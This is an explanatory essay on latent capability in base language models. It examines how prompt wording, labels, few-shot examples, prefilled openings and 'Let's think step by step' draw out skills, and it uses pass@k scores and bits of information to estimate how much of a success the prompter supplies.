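# Latent capability in base language models and the prompter's share of the intelligence

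## Base models and what a prompter supplies

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a document, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks; Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 of them. Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model that has had only this training is a base model. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini began as base models and then went through post-training, in which developers train the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason.

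A base model often fails a task when asked plainly, then succeeds when someone rewords the request, adds a few solved examples, or draws several outputs and keeps the best one. Researchers call the hidden skill a latent capability and the process of bringing it out elicitation. These terms leave open how much of the success is due to the model and how much to the prompter, who contributes by choosing the wording, the examples, or the output.

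### Why a continuation is not an answer

Write x for the text that a model receives, the prompt, and y for a continuation made of the tokens y₁, y₂, and so on up to yₙ. The probability of the whole continuation is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

A program generates text from the model by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. The same prompt can therefore lead to a correct solution on one run and rubbish on the next. A base model gives a distribution over continuations rather than a single response, and the text on the screen is one draw from that distribution.

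The process also doesn't naturally stop where a human reader would be satisfied. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code to predict the next token, by having it complete single Python functions. They had to cut off the output at strings such as the start of a new function definition, because Codex would otherwise have kept writing code.

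In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation correctly begins with George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on the same base, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs contain the fact, but the base model's output resembles a scraped web page, the kind of text it learned to predict.

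A base model's output sometimes drifts from the request at the first word. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported that the output might instead be about explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. On a web page, a line like that could well be one item in a list of similar ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's post-trained InstructGPT models, attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks.

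### What post-training changes

Post-training addresses this mismatch in several ways, which Lambert sorts by method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but on examples in a question-and-answer format. Preference training uses comparisons between outputs to push the model toward the kind people preferred. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and makes the successful attempts more likely. The resulting model still predicts text. In its account of the "persona selection model", Anthropic describes an assistant as a language model that fills in the assistant's turns of a dialogue.

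OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests one way to think about post-training, which is that it "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts alone. The reason given is that post-training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, too little to teach the model much. Yet people judging the outputs preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model probably did better because it followed requests more often, which preference scores reward, rather than because it knew more.

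The argument from small budgets is weaker now, though. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 5% of the total computation, and notes that the share has grown since. He expects the unlocking view to stay correct only for light post-training. An assistant's skills are therefore weak evidence about its base model, and finding out what the base model can do requires testing it directly.

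### The base models now under study

That requires a developer to publish the base model, and many do not. Even in the open Qwen3 family, Alibaba did not release the base version of the 32-billion-weight model (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025), although *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives its scores. Smaller Qwen3 base models are public, and researchers use them heavily.

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released more with Olmo 3, publishing the training data and intermediate versions along with the finished models, which have 7 and 32 billion weights. It trained three models from the same 7-billion-weight base: Think, which writes out its reasoning; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base. Researchers can therefore compare the base with the models made from it, and look up what the base was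 trained on. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights, including Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3.

These models are trained on more than raw internet text. Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data and written-out reasoning to a late stage of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for post-training. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens of training text for their successors, including textbooks, questions with answers, and instructions. Both are still base models by the usual definition, which depends on the training objective rather than the data. But a skill that surprises people in a 2025 base model may come from material that engineers wrote to produce that skill. This is less of a concern with GPT-3, though it is a much weaker model.

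### The same weights, two prompts

A prompt is the text that the model continues. A zero-shot prompt describes or implies a task without any solved examples, while a few-shot prompt gives solved examples followed by a new case. *The Prompt Report* (2024) reprints the standard example, which starts with an instruction to translate English into French, gives "sea otter => loutre de mer" and two or three similar pairs, and ends with "cheese =>" for the model to complete. This usage goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. In that paper, few-shot typically meant 10 to 100 examples. On the trivia question set TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more.

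*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a model's weights stay frozen while it processes a prompt, so the examples in the prompt affect the output only as text. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training.

Examples at least carry information about the task, but smaller changes to a prompt can also change what a base model does. If the prompt is the line "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, such as *Le dernier train part à huit heures*, the model often continues with a second French sentence. This is a reasonable prediction, because passages set for translation tend to run longer than one sentence and nothing in the prompt marks where this one ends. If the prompter keeps the instruction but puts the label "French:" before the sentence and adds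 a new line containing only "English:", the most probable continuation is "The last train leaves at eight", because hardly any document would continue in French there. GPT-3's measured translation scores also vary with such changes of format.

A tester who tried only the bare prompt would conclude that the model translates badly, but adding the two labels would change that conclusion. The labels contain no French vocabulary or grammar, and a person who speaks no French could have typed them. They indicate that the document is a bilingual list and that the English translation comes next.

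One could object that the first prompt was not a fair test. Brown and colleagues similarly concede that zero-shot prompts are in some cases "unfairly hard". Their example is a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, where even a person might be unsure what to include. When a model fails on such a request, the cause may be the vague wording rather than a lack of ability.

The person can also reach past the end of the prompt and write the start of the answer. This is a prefill: the person fixes the first tokens of the output and the model continues from there, with its weights unchanged. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, write the relation as

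$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

where c is the opening and y is the rest. Left to itself, the model has to produce c by chance and then y. Prefilling removes the first factor, and that can matter a lot: two fixed opening tokens took Olmo 3's 7-billion base model from 42% to 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems. For a base model the line between prompt and prefill is mostly bookkeeping, since it processes both as preceding text. The label "English:" could count as either.

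### Two measures

Percentages like these are usually pass@1 scores, which give the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. The more general pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. An average score can hide large differences between problems. Chen and colleagues report a pass@1 of 28.8% for the largest Codex model over 164 programming problems, but on three problems that they print in full, the probabilities that a single sample passed the tests were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. It would be odd to say simply that the model can or cannot solve the last of these.

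The other measure is the bit, the unit of information. Stone (2018), in *Information Theory*, introduces it with a traveller who does not know the way. At each fork, the traveller needs one bit to choose between left and right. Three forks lead to eight equally likely destinations, so directions to one of them take three bits. An event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, and for p = 1/8 that is log₂ 8 = 3. By this formula, correct samples on the three Codex problems carry about 0.15, 2.6 and 7.6 bits respectively.

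Bits can measure how much a prompter helps. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the bare translation prompt leads to a correct translation in one draw out of eight, and the labelled prompt in one out of two. A success then carries 3 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second, so the labels have done 2 bits of narrowing. This doesn't measure how much thought went into the labels, since a lucky typo could narrow the output by the same amount.

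### What the person brings

Prompters differ in how much they contribute, and much of the disagreement over latent capability comes from lumping their contributions together. A person can supply:

- the task itself, meaning the decision that this French sentence should become an English one, and the standard for what counts as success;
- the wording, which includes labels, line breaks, any prefill and the point at which to cut the output off;
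- examples, which show the format and sometimes give away part of the content;
- a method, as when the prompt tells the model to add two long numbers column by column and carry the ones;
- the choice among outputs, made by eye or by a rule such as a set of automatic tests.

Published scores for base models normally include some of this help. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, thirteen of the fifteen benchmarks for the base models use prompts with solved examples, and the other two, both coding benchmarks, are zero-shot. Including examples is sensible because a base model may never produce a gradable answer without them, but it means the published score reflects the prompt as well as the model.

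Whether an ability belongs to the model is a separate question from whose intelligence its success shows. In the translation case, if the prompter knows no French, it is hard to see where the English sentence could have come from except the model, though some philosophical accounts require more than this for having an ability. A prompter who spells out every step of a calculation may get a correct result because the model can follow steps, but the prompter still deserves the credit for knowing which steps to take. Similarly, a model that produces one good proof in a thousand outputs can sometimes write proofs, but picking that one out takes a prompter who can recognise them.

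The division of work between model and prompter bears on whether a system without goals of its own can count as generally intelligent. A base model will continue a recipe, a lawsuit or a proof, but the goal of getting a proof comes from the prompter. If general intelligence means skill over a very wide range of tasks, whoever sets them, a base model is at least a candidate. If it also requires choosing aims and noticing when the work has gone off course, the prompter is supplying part of what is required. Even under the first definition, the model's share of the skill depends on how many tasks the same prompt works for. Two labels that work for any French sentence leave most of the skill with the model, but its share would be much smaller if every problem needed a new page of guidance.

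## How wording and examples pick out a task

Adding the labels "French:" and "English:" is one of several ways to pick out a task for a base model. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) describe three that they used on GPT-3: naming the task, invoking a character or scene, and giving demonstrations.

### Names, proxies and demonstrations

Naming a task is the most compact way to specify it. The prompter can write "translate", write a longer description such as "rephrase this paragraph so that a 2nd grader can understand it", or lay the text out so that the task is obvious, as the two labels do. None of these explains how to do the task. "Translate French to English" can replace an endless list of sentence pairs, but only if the model's training has already tied those words to translating. A phrase that triggers step-by-step reasoning works the same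 way.

When a behaviour has no handy name, a prompter can evoke it with a proxy, such as a familiar character or situation. Suppose someone wants GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes. Reynolds and McDonell warn that asking for exactly that may well produce a comic dialogue in which one speaker keeps telling the other they are wrong and grows more exasperated. A conversation between a teacher and a student already implies all three qualities, and it tends to stay on course because so much text follows that pattern. Putting a moral question to Gandhi or Ayn Rand similarly replaces paragraphs of criteria, but the prompter also gets everything else that writers associate with the figure, wanted or not.

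Demonstration is another name for few-shot prompting. It suits tasks that have an unusual format or are easier to show than to describe. It works on a base model because lists that repeat one pattern are common in ordinary text. However, the model processes the list as a single document and won't necessarily treat the examples as separate. If two example sentences are about a train, for instance, the model may continue them as a story about a train.

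### Ruling out the wrong continuations

A person who receives an ambiguous request picks one reading, but a base model's output distribution covers the ways any writer might have continued the text, whatever their purpose. A good prompt therefore has to fit the continuation the prompter wants and fit other continuations badly.

Reynolds and McDonell show this by repairing the bare translation prompt in stages. A line break after the French sentence helps, but the French passage could still continue on the next line. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" helps a little more. Quotation marks also help, but a French passage may contain quoted dialogue. None of these changes is as reliable as the two labels. When GPT-3 failed on the bare prompt, it often hadn't attempted a translation. Instead, it produced more French or a row of underscores, as if for a student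 to fill in. An average score doesn't distinguish these failures from bad translations, so Reynolds and McDonell recommend reporting results both with and without them.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that when a prompt asked for the answer in a box and illustrated this with a box containing the word ANSWER, models output the box with that word still in it. Of six prompt wordings, one with a single solved example gave the highest accuracy on four of the six models. A solved example has a real answer in the box instead of the word ANSWER, so copying that word no longer fits the pattern.

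Ruling things out can shade into giving the answer away. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, discuss earlier tests of whether models know what office a person held. The wording "is elected" scored better than "has the position of", but "elected" also excludes professors and favours presidents. Some of the better score may come from the prompter's hint. (Prompts that a program has optimised on data carry this risk to a greater degree.)

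### Ten examples against a colon

Reynolds and McDonell used French-to-English translation to test what examples do. They ran two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, and measured BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its word sequences overlap with those of a human translation. The "simple colon" prompt consists of the two language labels. The "master translator" prompt gives a French phrase and then describes a masterful translator flawlessly translating it into English, so the translator serves as a proxy.

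| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Original GPT-3 format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Original GPT-3 format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Ten examples added about nine points on either model with the original format, but almost nothing with the colon prompt. On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples beat the original format with ten. Adding a single example made the colon prompt worse. When Reynolds and McDonell inspected the outputs, they found that GPT-3 had carried over the example's subject matter, as if the new sentence continued the same narrative.

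Reynolds and McDonell conclude that the examples mostly locate a task that GPT-3 learned in training, rather than teach it one. For translation this is hard to dispute, because ten sentence pairs contain far too little French to learn the language from. The experiment gives only weak support for broader claims, since it covers one language pair and reports only averages. On Babbage, the colon prompt without examples scores slightly below the original format with ten. OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples, 36.4 and 38.3 for models of about these sizes, are also higher than any in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test because of limits on access. They predicted that excluding the cases in which GPT-3 never attempted a translation would remove most of the gap between no examples and 64, but they did not check this.

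### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe task location mathematically. "In-context learning" means doing a task better because of material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which governs what tends to follow what. To predict the later sentences well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones. The same inference works on a list of examples. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

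Written with tasks in place of concepts, the account is:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(y \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The term p(task | prompt) is the probability of each possible task given the prompt, and p(y | task, prompt) is the probability of the output y given the task and prompt. The second term reflects the model's skill at the task. A model can fail because the prompt gives the right task too little probability or because the model does that task badly, and a score alone does not distinguish these causes.

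Some invented numbers show how quickly examples can shift the weights. Suppose a prompt starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the document is a translation list, a probability of 10%. Suppose also that each solved pair is five times likelier to appear in such a list than in any of the alternatives. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by five for each pair:

- after one example, 5 to 9, or 36%;
- after two, 25 to 9, or 74%;
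- after three, 125 to 9, which is about 14 to 1, or 93%.

If the model translates correctly 80% of the time when the task is settled, and never otherwise, the three examples raise its success rate from 8% to about 75%. By the measure in the previous section, they have supplied 3.2 bits without changing the model's knowledge of French. A fourth example would raise the rate only to 79%. A single label could have the same effect as all three examples if it were 125 times more likely to appear in a translation list than elsewhere.

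Xie and colleagues prove a version of this for documents that a simple random process generates. The weight of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, provided that an example adds more information about the right concept than the awkward joins between examples take away. A list of people and their nationalities might put "Mahatma Gandhi" right after "German", but in biographies an occupation usually follows "German" and "Mahatma Gandhi" almost never does, so each join is evidence for some other kind of document. That could be why one example sometimes does worse than none. Xie and colleagues saw this in small models they trained on artificial data, where the order of the examples also mattered.

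The proof assumes that the task is already among the concepts in the training data. It explains how examples could locate a task, but it cannot by itself prove that they never do more than that.

Real models also depart from Bayes' rule. *AutoElicit* (2024) summarises work showing that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian predictor must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a predictor gives a coin a 60% chance of heads, then draws imaginary tosses from its own forecast and adds them to the record. Each toss may move the forecast up or down, but on average it should stay at 60%, whereas in language models the average drifts. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) covers several later Bayesian accounts, including work in which models imitated a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of function absent from their training.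 The formula is best treated as an approximation that gives the right direction for an effect but not necessarily the right size.

Li and Campbell (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, also found evidence inside the models. They extracted internal vectors that carry a task over to another copy of a model without the full prompt, which is roughly what we would expect if a prompt selects a task. But these vectors become active only at certain tokens and sometimes cover only part of the task, a patchier pattern than the smoothly rising odds described above.

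### Random labels and irrelevant instructions

If examples only locate a task, it should not matter much whether their answers are right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They took six language models of 774 million to 175 billion weights, including the base version of GPT-3, and scored each in two ways, for twelve set-ups. One of the six, MetaICL, had extra training on lists of examples and is not strictly a base model. Each prompt contained 16 examples, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random from the permitted set.

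Giving the examples random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Other changes lowered it more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. Examples without labels worked about as well as no examples, or worse.

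The Bayesian account fits this fairly well. A film review followed by "positive" or "negative" already marks the document as a list of sentiment judgments. Correct labels would be needed only to rule out a list in which "positive" means bad, and hardly anyone writes such lists. The account also predicts diminishing returns from additional examples, and Min and colleagues observed little improvement beyond eight.

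However, several of the models did little better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could hardly lower their scores there. The averages also hide some large drops. On a set of financial news phrases, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 14 points. Making every label wrong lowered its overall classification score by nearly 10.

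Whether the example answers need to be correct seems to depend on what else in the prompt identifies the task. Wu and colleagues tested Llama 2, a base model with 7 billion weights, on the birth year of the physicist Peter Grünberg, which is 1939. After two sentences of the form "Albert Einstein was born in 1872", both with false years, the model still produced 1939. They then used bare pairs of names and years. With four correct pairs the model again produced 1939, but when three of the four had false years it produced 2007. The phrase "was born in" had conveyed the question in the earlier prompt, and without it only the pairs could do so. Grünberg's birth year was not in any of the prompts, so it must have come from the weights. Across four open models, long lists of bare pairs drew out 61% of the facts tested, compared with 45% for human-written prompts.

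Later work supports one part of the 2022 result and weakens another. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), on detecting advertisements for illicit goods, again found that 32 examples without labels did worse than no examples. But the claim that correct labels hardly matter is too strong as a general rule. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gave Llama base models long lists of examples and compared two equally accurate sets of labels, one with random errors and one with the errors the model made when it labeled the data itself. The model's own labels did substantially better every time, plausibly because they fit a concept it already had. So random errors do hurt, perhaps partly because they make it harder for the model to locate the task.

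Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, ran a similar experiment on instructions. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates. Some were sensible, some were misleading ("is this a sports news?"), some were irrelevant, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long, and some had no added words. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did about equally well with sensible, misleading and irrelevant templates, and clearly worse only with those that had no added words.

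This result doesn't show that wording is unimportant to a base model. The sixteen examples had already identified the task, so the instruction could add little. Without examples, GPT-3 scored barely above chance with every template, which left no room for wording to make a difference. Most of the other models in the study learned from the examples by changing their weights, so their results are weak evidence about prompting. One exception is T0++, a post-trained model that was given only a prompt. It scored 78% when prompted to say whether the sentence was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored 52.7%.

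Current models, at least small post-trained ones, still neglect instructions in this way. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of categories for political texts with the definitions swapped, so that the name of one kind of protest appeared with the definition of another. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B followed the swapped definitions 10.75% of the time and the ordinary meaning of the names 55.80% of the time. Changing the labels on the examples without changing the texts did redirect the answers. This counts against a strong reading of Min and colleagues, though the examples here were chosen for their similarity to the text being classified, not sampled at random.

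In the same experiment, on the two tasks where the examples helped most, simply choosing the most common label among the examples, without a language model, recovered 74 to 93% of the improvement. So most of the extra accuracy on those tasks came from the person who assembled the examples.

### Order and punctuation

Other changes to a prompt often affect accuracy even though they should make no difference. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier findings that reordering the same examples can change accuracy widely, that the best order for one model often fails on another, and that format changes alone have moved scores by as much as 76 points on some tasks. The paper's own experiment varied only the character separating the examples. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 to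 29 points for three post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion weights. For GPT-4o it was 46 points, from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?". Specifying the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14 points, as one would expect if some of its errors came from failing to identify where each example ended.

Some of this fragility comes from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave post-trained models twelve wordings of the same questions. When answers were scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, Google's Gemma 2 got from 25% to 90% on a science exam, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged the written answers by their meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested twelve post-trained models with 26 reasonable set-ups and found a compatible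 result. One model scored from 31% to 89% with the same weights and questions, and the scoring method mattered more than the wording or the order of the options.

The older reports of extreme sensitivity therefore overstate how much the answers themselves change in modern assistants. They are less misleading about base models, because writing a second French sentence instead of a translation is a failure under any scoring method, and post-training exists partly to prevent it. Even in assistants, scoring probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since Su and colleagues found that good separators direct more of a model's internal attention to the tokens needed for the answer.

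### When the prompt brings something new

A strict location theory implies that a model cannot learn a rule from the prompt if that rule was absent from its training. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented words. In one prompt, the ending "-or" means big, "-il" small, "-um" one and "-nak" many. The prompt shows three of the four combinations, such as *zud-or-um* for one big zud, and the model must then give the form for many big wugs. A model that applies the definitions will answer *wug-or-nak*, while one that copies the nearest example will answer *wug-or-um*. The endings change with every prompt, so the model cannot rely on stored vocabulary.

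Of 17 open models, six strongly preferred the copied form, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three had no strong preference. Size did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B, from an older family, copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule. Yang and colleagues also followed the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 through its training. The model began to choose the correct form more often than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and could write it without being shown options only after about 3.6 trillion. This may be one reason studies of earlier base models found so little learning from examples.

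Constructed languages are a less artificial test. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) had models translate 21 of them, with and without entries from a word list in the prompt. Some, such as Interlingua, borrow their vocabulary from existing languages, so a reader of English can guess that *human* and *dignitate* mean "human" and "dignity". Others, such as Kotava, have wholly invented vocabulary. When Qwen3.5-9B translated into English, the word lists added 9.8 points on a 100-point scale for languages with invented vocabulary and 5.1 for those with borrowed words. The lists helped more when the model had less knowledge to draw on, the opposite of what one would expect if they only located existing knowledge.

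Even these languages have websites and fan communities, so they may appear in a model's training data. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) avoids this by enciphering Latin and French to make languages that cannot be in any model's training data, then supplying a grammar book for each. The grammar books contain translated sentences, as real ones do, so it is hard to tell whether a model learned from the explanations or only from those sentences.

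Long lists of examples can also override what a word normally means. In *Seeing the Unseen*, reversed or meaningless labels did badly at first, but in some models they caught up with ordinary labels as the number of examples grew. In others, the meaningless labels never caught up. The odds calculation suggests why length matters. If lists with reversed labels start at odds of 1 to 1,000 and each consistently reversed example doubles them, ten examples bring the odds to about even and twenty to about 1,000 to 1. Random labels would not shift the odds this way, because they do not agree on any alternative. In work that Su and colleagues review, models given hundreds of examples also became much less sensitive to the order of the examples.

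How much models can learn from a prompt keeps changing. *CL-bench* (February 2026) tested models on 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge from supplied documents. The best model, the post-trained GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, but that figure is already old and doesn't establish a limit.

Even the wug prompt probably locates a task that the models met in training, namely "apply the definitions above". The formula allows for this, because p(y | task, prompt) depends on the prompt as well as the task. But the model supplies the French and English vocabulary for the colon prompt, while for the wug prompt it supplies a general skill at combining definitions, and the person who wrote the definitions supplies every ending.

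## Prompts that start reasoning and prompts that supply the method

Prompts for reasoning differ in much the same way as the colon prompt and the wug prompt. Some only get the model to write out its working, and the model supplies the steps. Others spell out the steps, and the model applies them to new numbers. Either kind can turn a failure into a success, so a higher score doesn't show whether the method came from the prompt or the model.

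### "Let's think step by step"

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, and a model that answers immediately has to fit the whole calculation within that limit. Writing out the steps spreads the calculation over many tokens, and each new token can build on the results already written.

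The earliest version put worked solutions into the examples of a few-shot prompt. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that one sentence could produce much of the same improvement. They wrote the question after "Q:", began the answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. They then appended "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to the model's reasoning to get the final answer. The sentence is a prefill because it begins the model's answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion weights, from 12.5% to 43.0%. PaLM scored only 17.9% with ordinary examples and 56.9% with worked ones.

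The sentence contains no arithmetic, so the steps must have come from PaLM. Small models gained little from it, as one would expect if the sentence can only start a procedure the model can already carry out.

Kojima and colleagues also compared wordings, using a post-trained InstructGPT model and a set of arithmetic problems. The model scored 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 77.3% with the single word "First," and 57.5% with "Let's think". With "Abrakadabra!" it scored 15.5%, slightly worse than with nothing added (17.7%). "First," contains no instruction to reason, but text that begins with it usually goes on to list steps. Worked examples on the wrong subject helped much less than "Let's think step by step". When the prompt contained solved multiple-choice common-sense questions, the same model scored only 27.0% on the arithmetic problems.

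### Finding an opening without an answer key

Wang and colleagues reduced this kind of help to two tokens. Their main prompt for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model begins "Solve the following math problem step by step", so it already contains the phrase from 2022. The last line is a reminder to put the answer after "Answer:", and it has no full stop. Olmo usually begins its continuation with the missing full stop.

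Olmo's accuracy depends heavily on what it writes after the full stop. In 2,000 unaided answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it wrote a blank line 29% of the time, and 71.6% of those answers were correct. It wrote a single line break 56% of the time, and only 24.8% of those answers were correct. After a single line break, the most common next words were "Answer", which leads to a guess, and "Problem", which leads to a restatement of the question.

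This is only a correlation, because easy problems might invite better openings. To test the effect directly, Wang and colleagues prefilled the opening, which they chose as follows:

1. Using 30 training problems, they listed the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the model was most likely to produce.
2. For each opening, they sampled 16 answers to each problem.
3. They measured how far the 16 answers agreed, using entropy. It is 0 bits if all 16 are the same and 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers.
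4. They kept the opening with the lowest average entropy, after a check that it did not leave too many problems without any answer.

The procedure needs no answer key. A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, so the method could fail elsewhere, but it worked well here. It picked a full stop and blank line followed by "Okay", which had an average entropy of 0.44 bits, against 1.46 with no fixed opening. In a wider search over 500 openings, the best scored only 1.1 percentage points higher on MATH-500 than the one the procedure picked. For Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter base model, with a different prompt, the procedure picked "Alright" and a comma.

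In one problem, the 834 students who take music make up two-thirds of a school, and the task is to find how many students the school has. When the response begins with "Answer", Olmo gives 1002, which is wrong. When it begins with "Okay", Olmo writes 335 tokens of working and reaches the correct answer, 1251.

The table gives pass@1 scores in percent. The "RL" columns show the same base models after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. AMC 23 and AIME 2024 are small sets of harder contest problems, and HumanEval is the programming set that OpenAI used for Codex.

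| Test | Olmo, no cue | Olmo, cue | Olmo, RL | Qwen, no cue | Qwen, cue | Qwen, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

On Qwen, the cue matches reinforcement learning on all four mathematics tests but lowers the programming score. On Olmo, reinforcement learning still scores higher on the two hardest sets, so it must have added something there that the cue did not. But Olmo could already solve most of MATH-500 before reinforcement learning. Given 16 tries and no cue, it solved 94.0% of the problems at least once, and the cue raised this only to 95.4%.

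### Where reinforcement learning changes the model

Reinforcement learning could raise accuracy by making good openings more common or by improving what the model writes after them. These changes correspond to the first and second factors of p(c | x) p(y | x, c). Wang and colleagues found that most of the change was in the first. When they gave the base and trained models the same preceding text, the models' next-token probabilities differed most in the first two positions and rather little afterwards. Training raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo, and that of "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen.

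When the trained Olmo model wrote the opening and the base model continued, accuracy was 77.7%, slightly above the trained model's own 75.1%. When the base model wrote the opening and the trained model continued, accuracy was 43.7%, close to the base model's own 41.7%. These figures are hard to explain if training mainly taught Olmo better mathematics.

A further experiment supports this. Before any training, fixing the cue gave about as much accuracy as 100 steps of reinforcement learning on Olmo and 50 on Qwen. Training with the cue already in place added little. Making the cue likely through a small edit to one weight matrix had a similar effect.

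All this applies to reinforcement learning done directly on a base model. The full post-training that produced Olmo 3 Think brings a 7-billion-parameter model to 96.5% on MATH-500, nearly 19 points higher than the cue achieves, and adding the cue to Think has no effect. Longer training may well teach skills that no opening would bring out.

### How many bits the cue supplies

A person who forces an opening with probability 0.14 supplies −log₂ 0.14, or about 2.8 bits. Choosing that opening from 20 candidates adds at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, for a total of about 7 bits. This total overstates the person's contribution, because the two figures partly count the same choice and because the search chose the opening from the model's own answers without anyone judging them.

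Seven bits are far too few to contain solutions. The prompt uses the same two tokens for all 500 problems, and even one yes-or-no hint per problem would take 500 bits.

There is also a limit on how much a likely opening can achieve. Some unaided answers begin with the cue anyway, and those count towards the unaided success rate:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid x) \;\ge\; p(c \mid x)\; p(\text{correct} \mid x, c)$$

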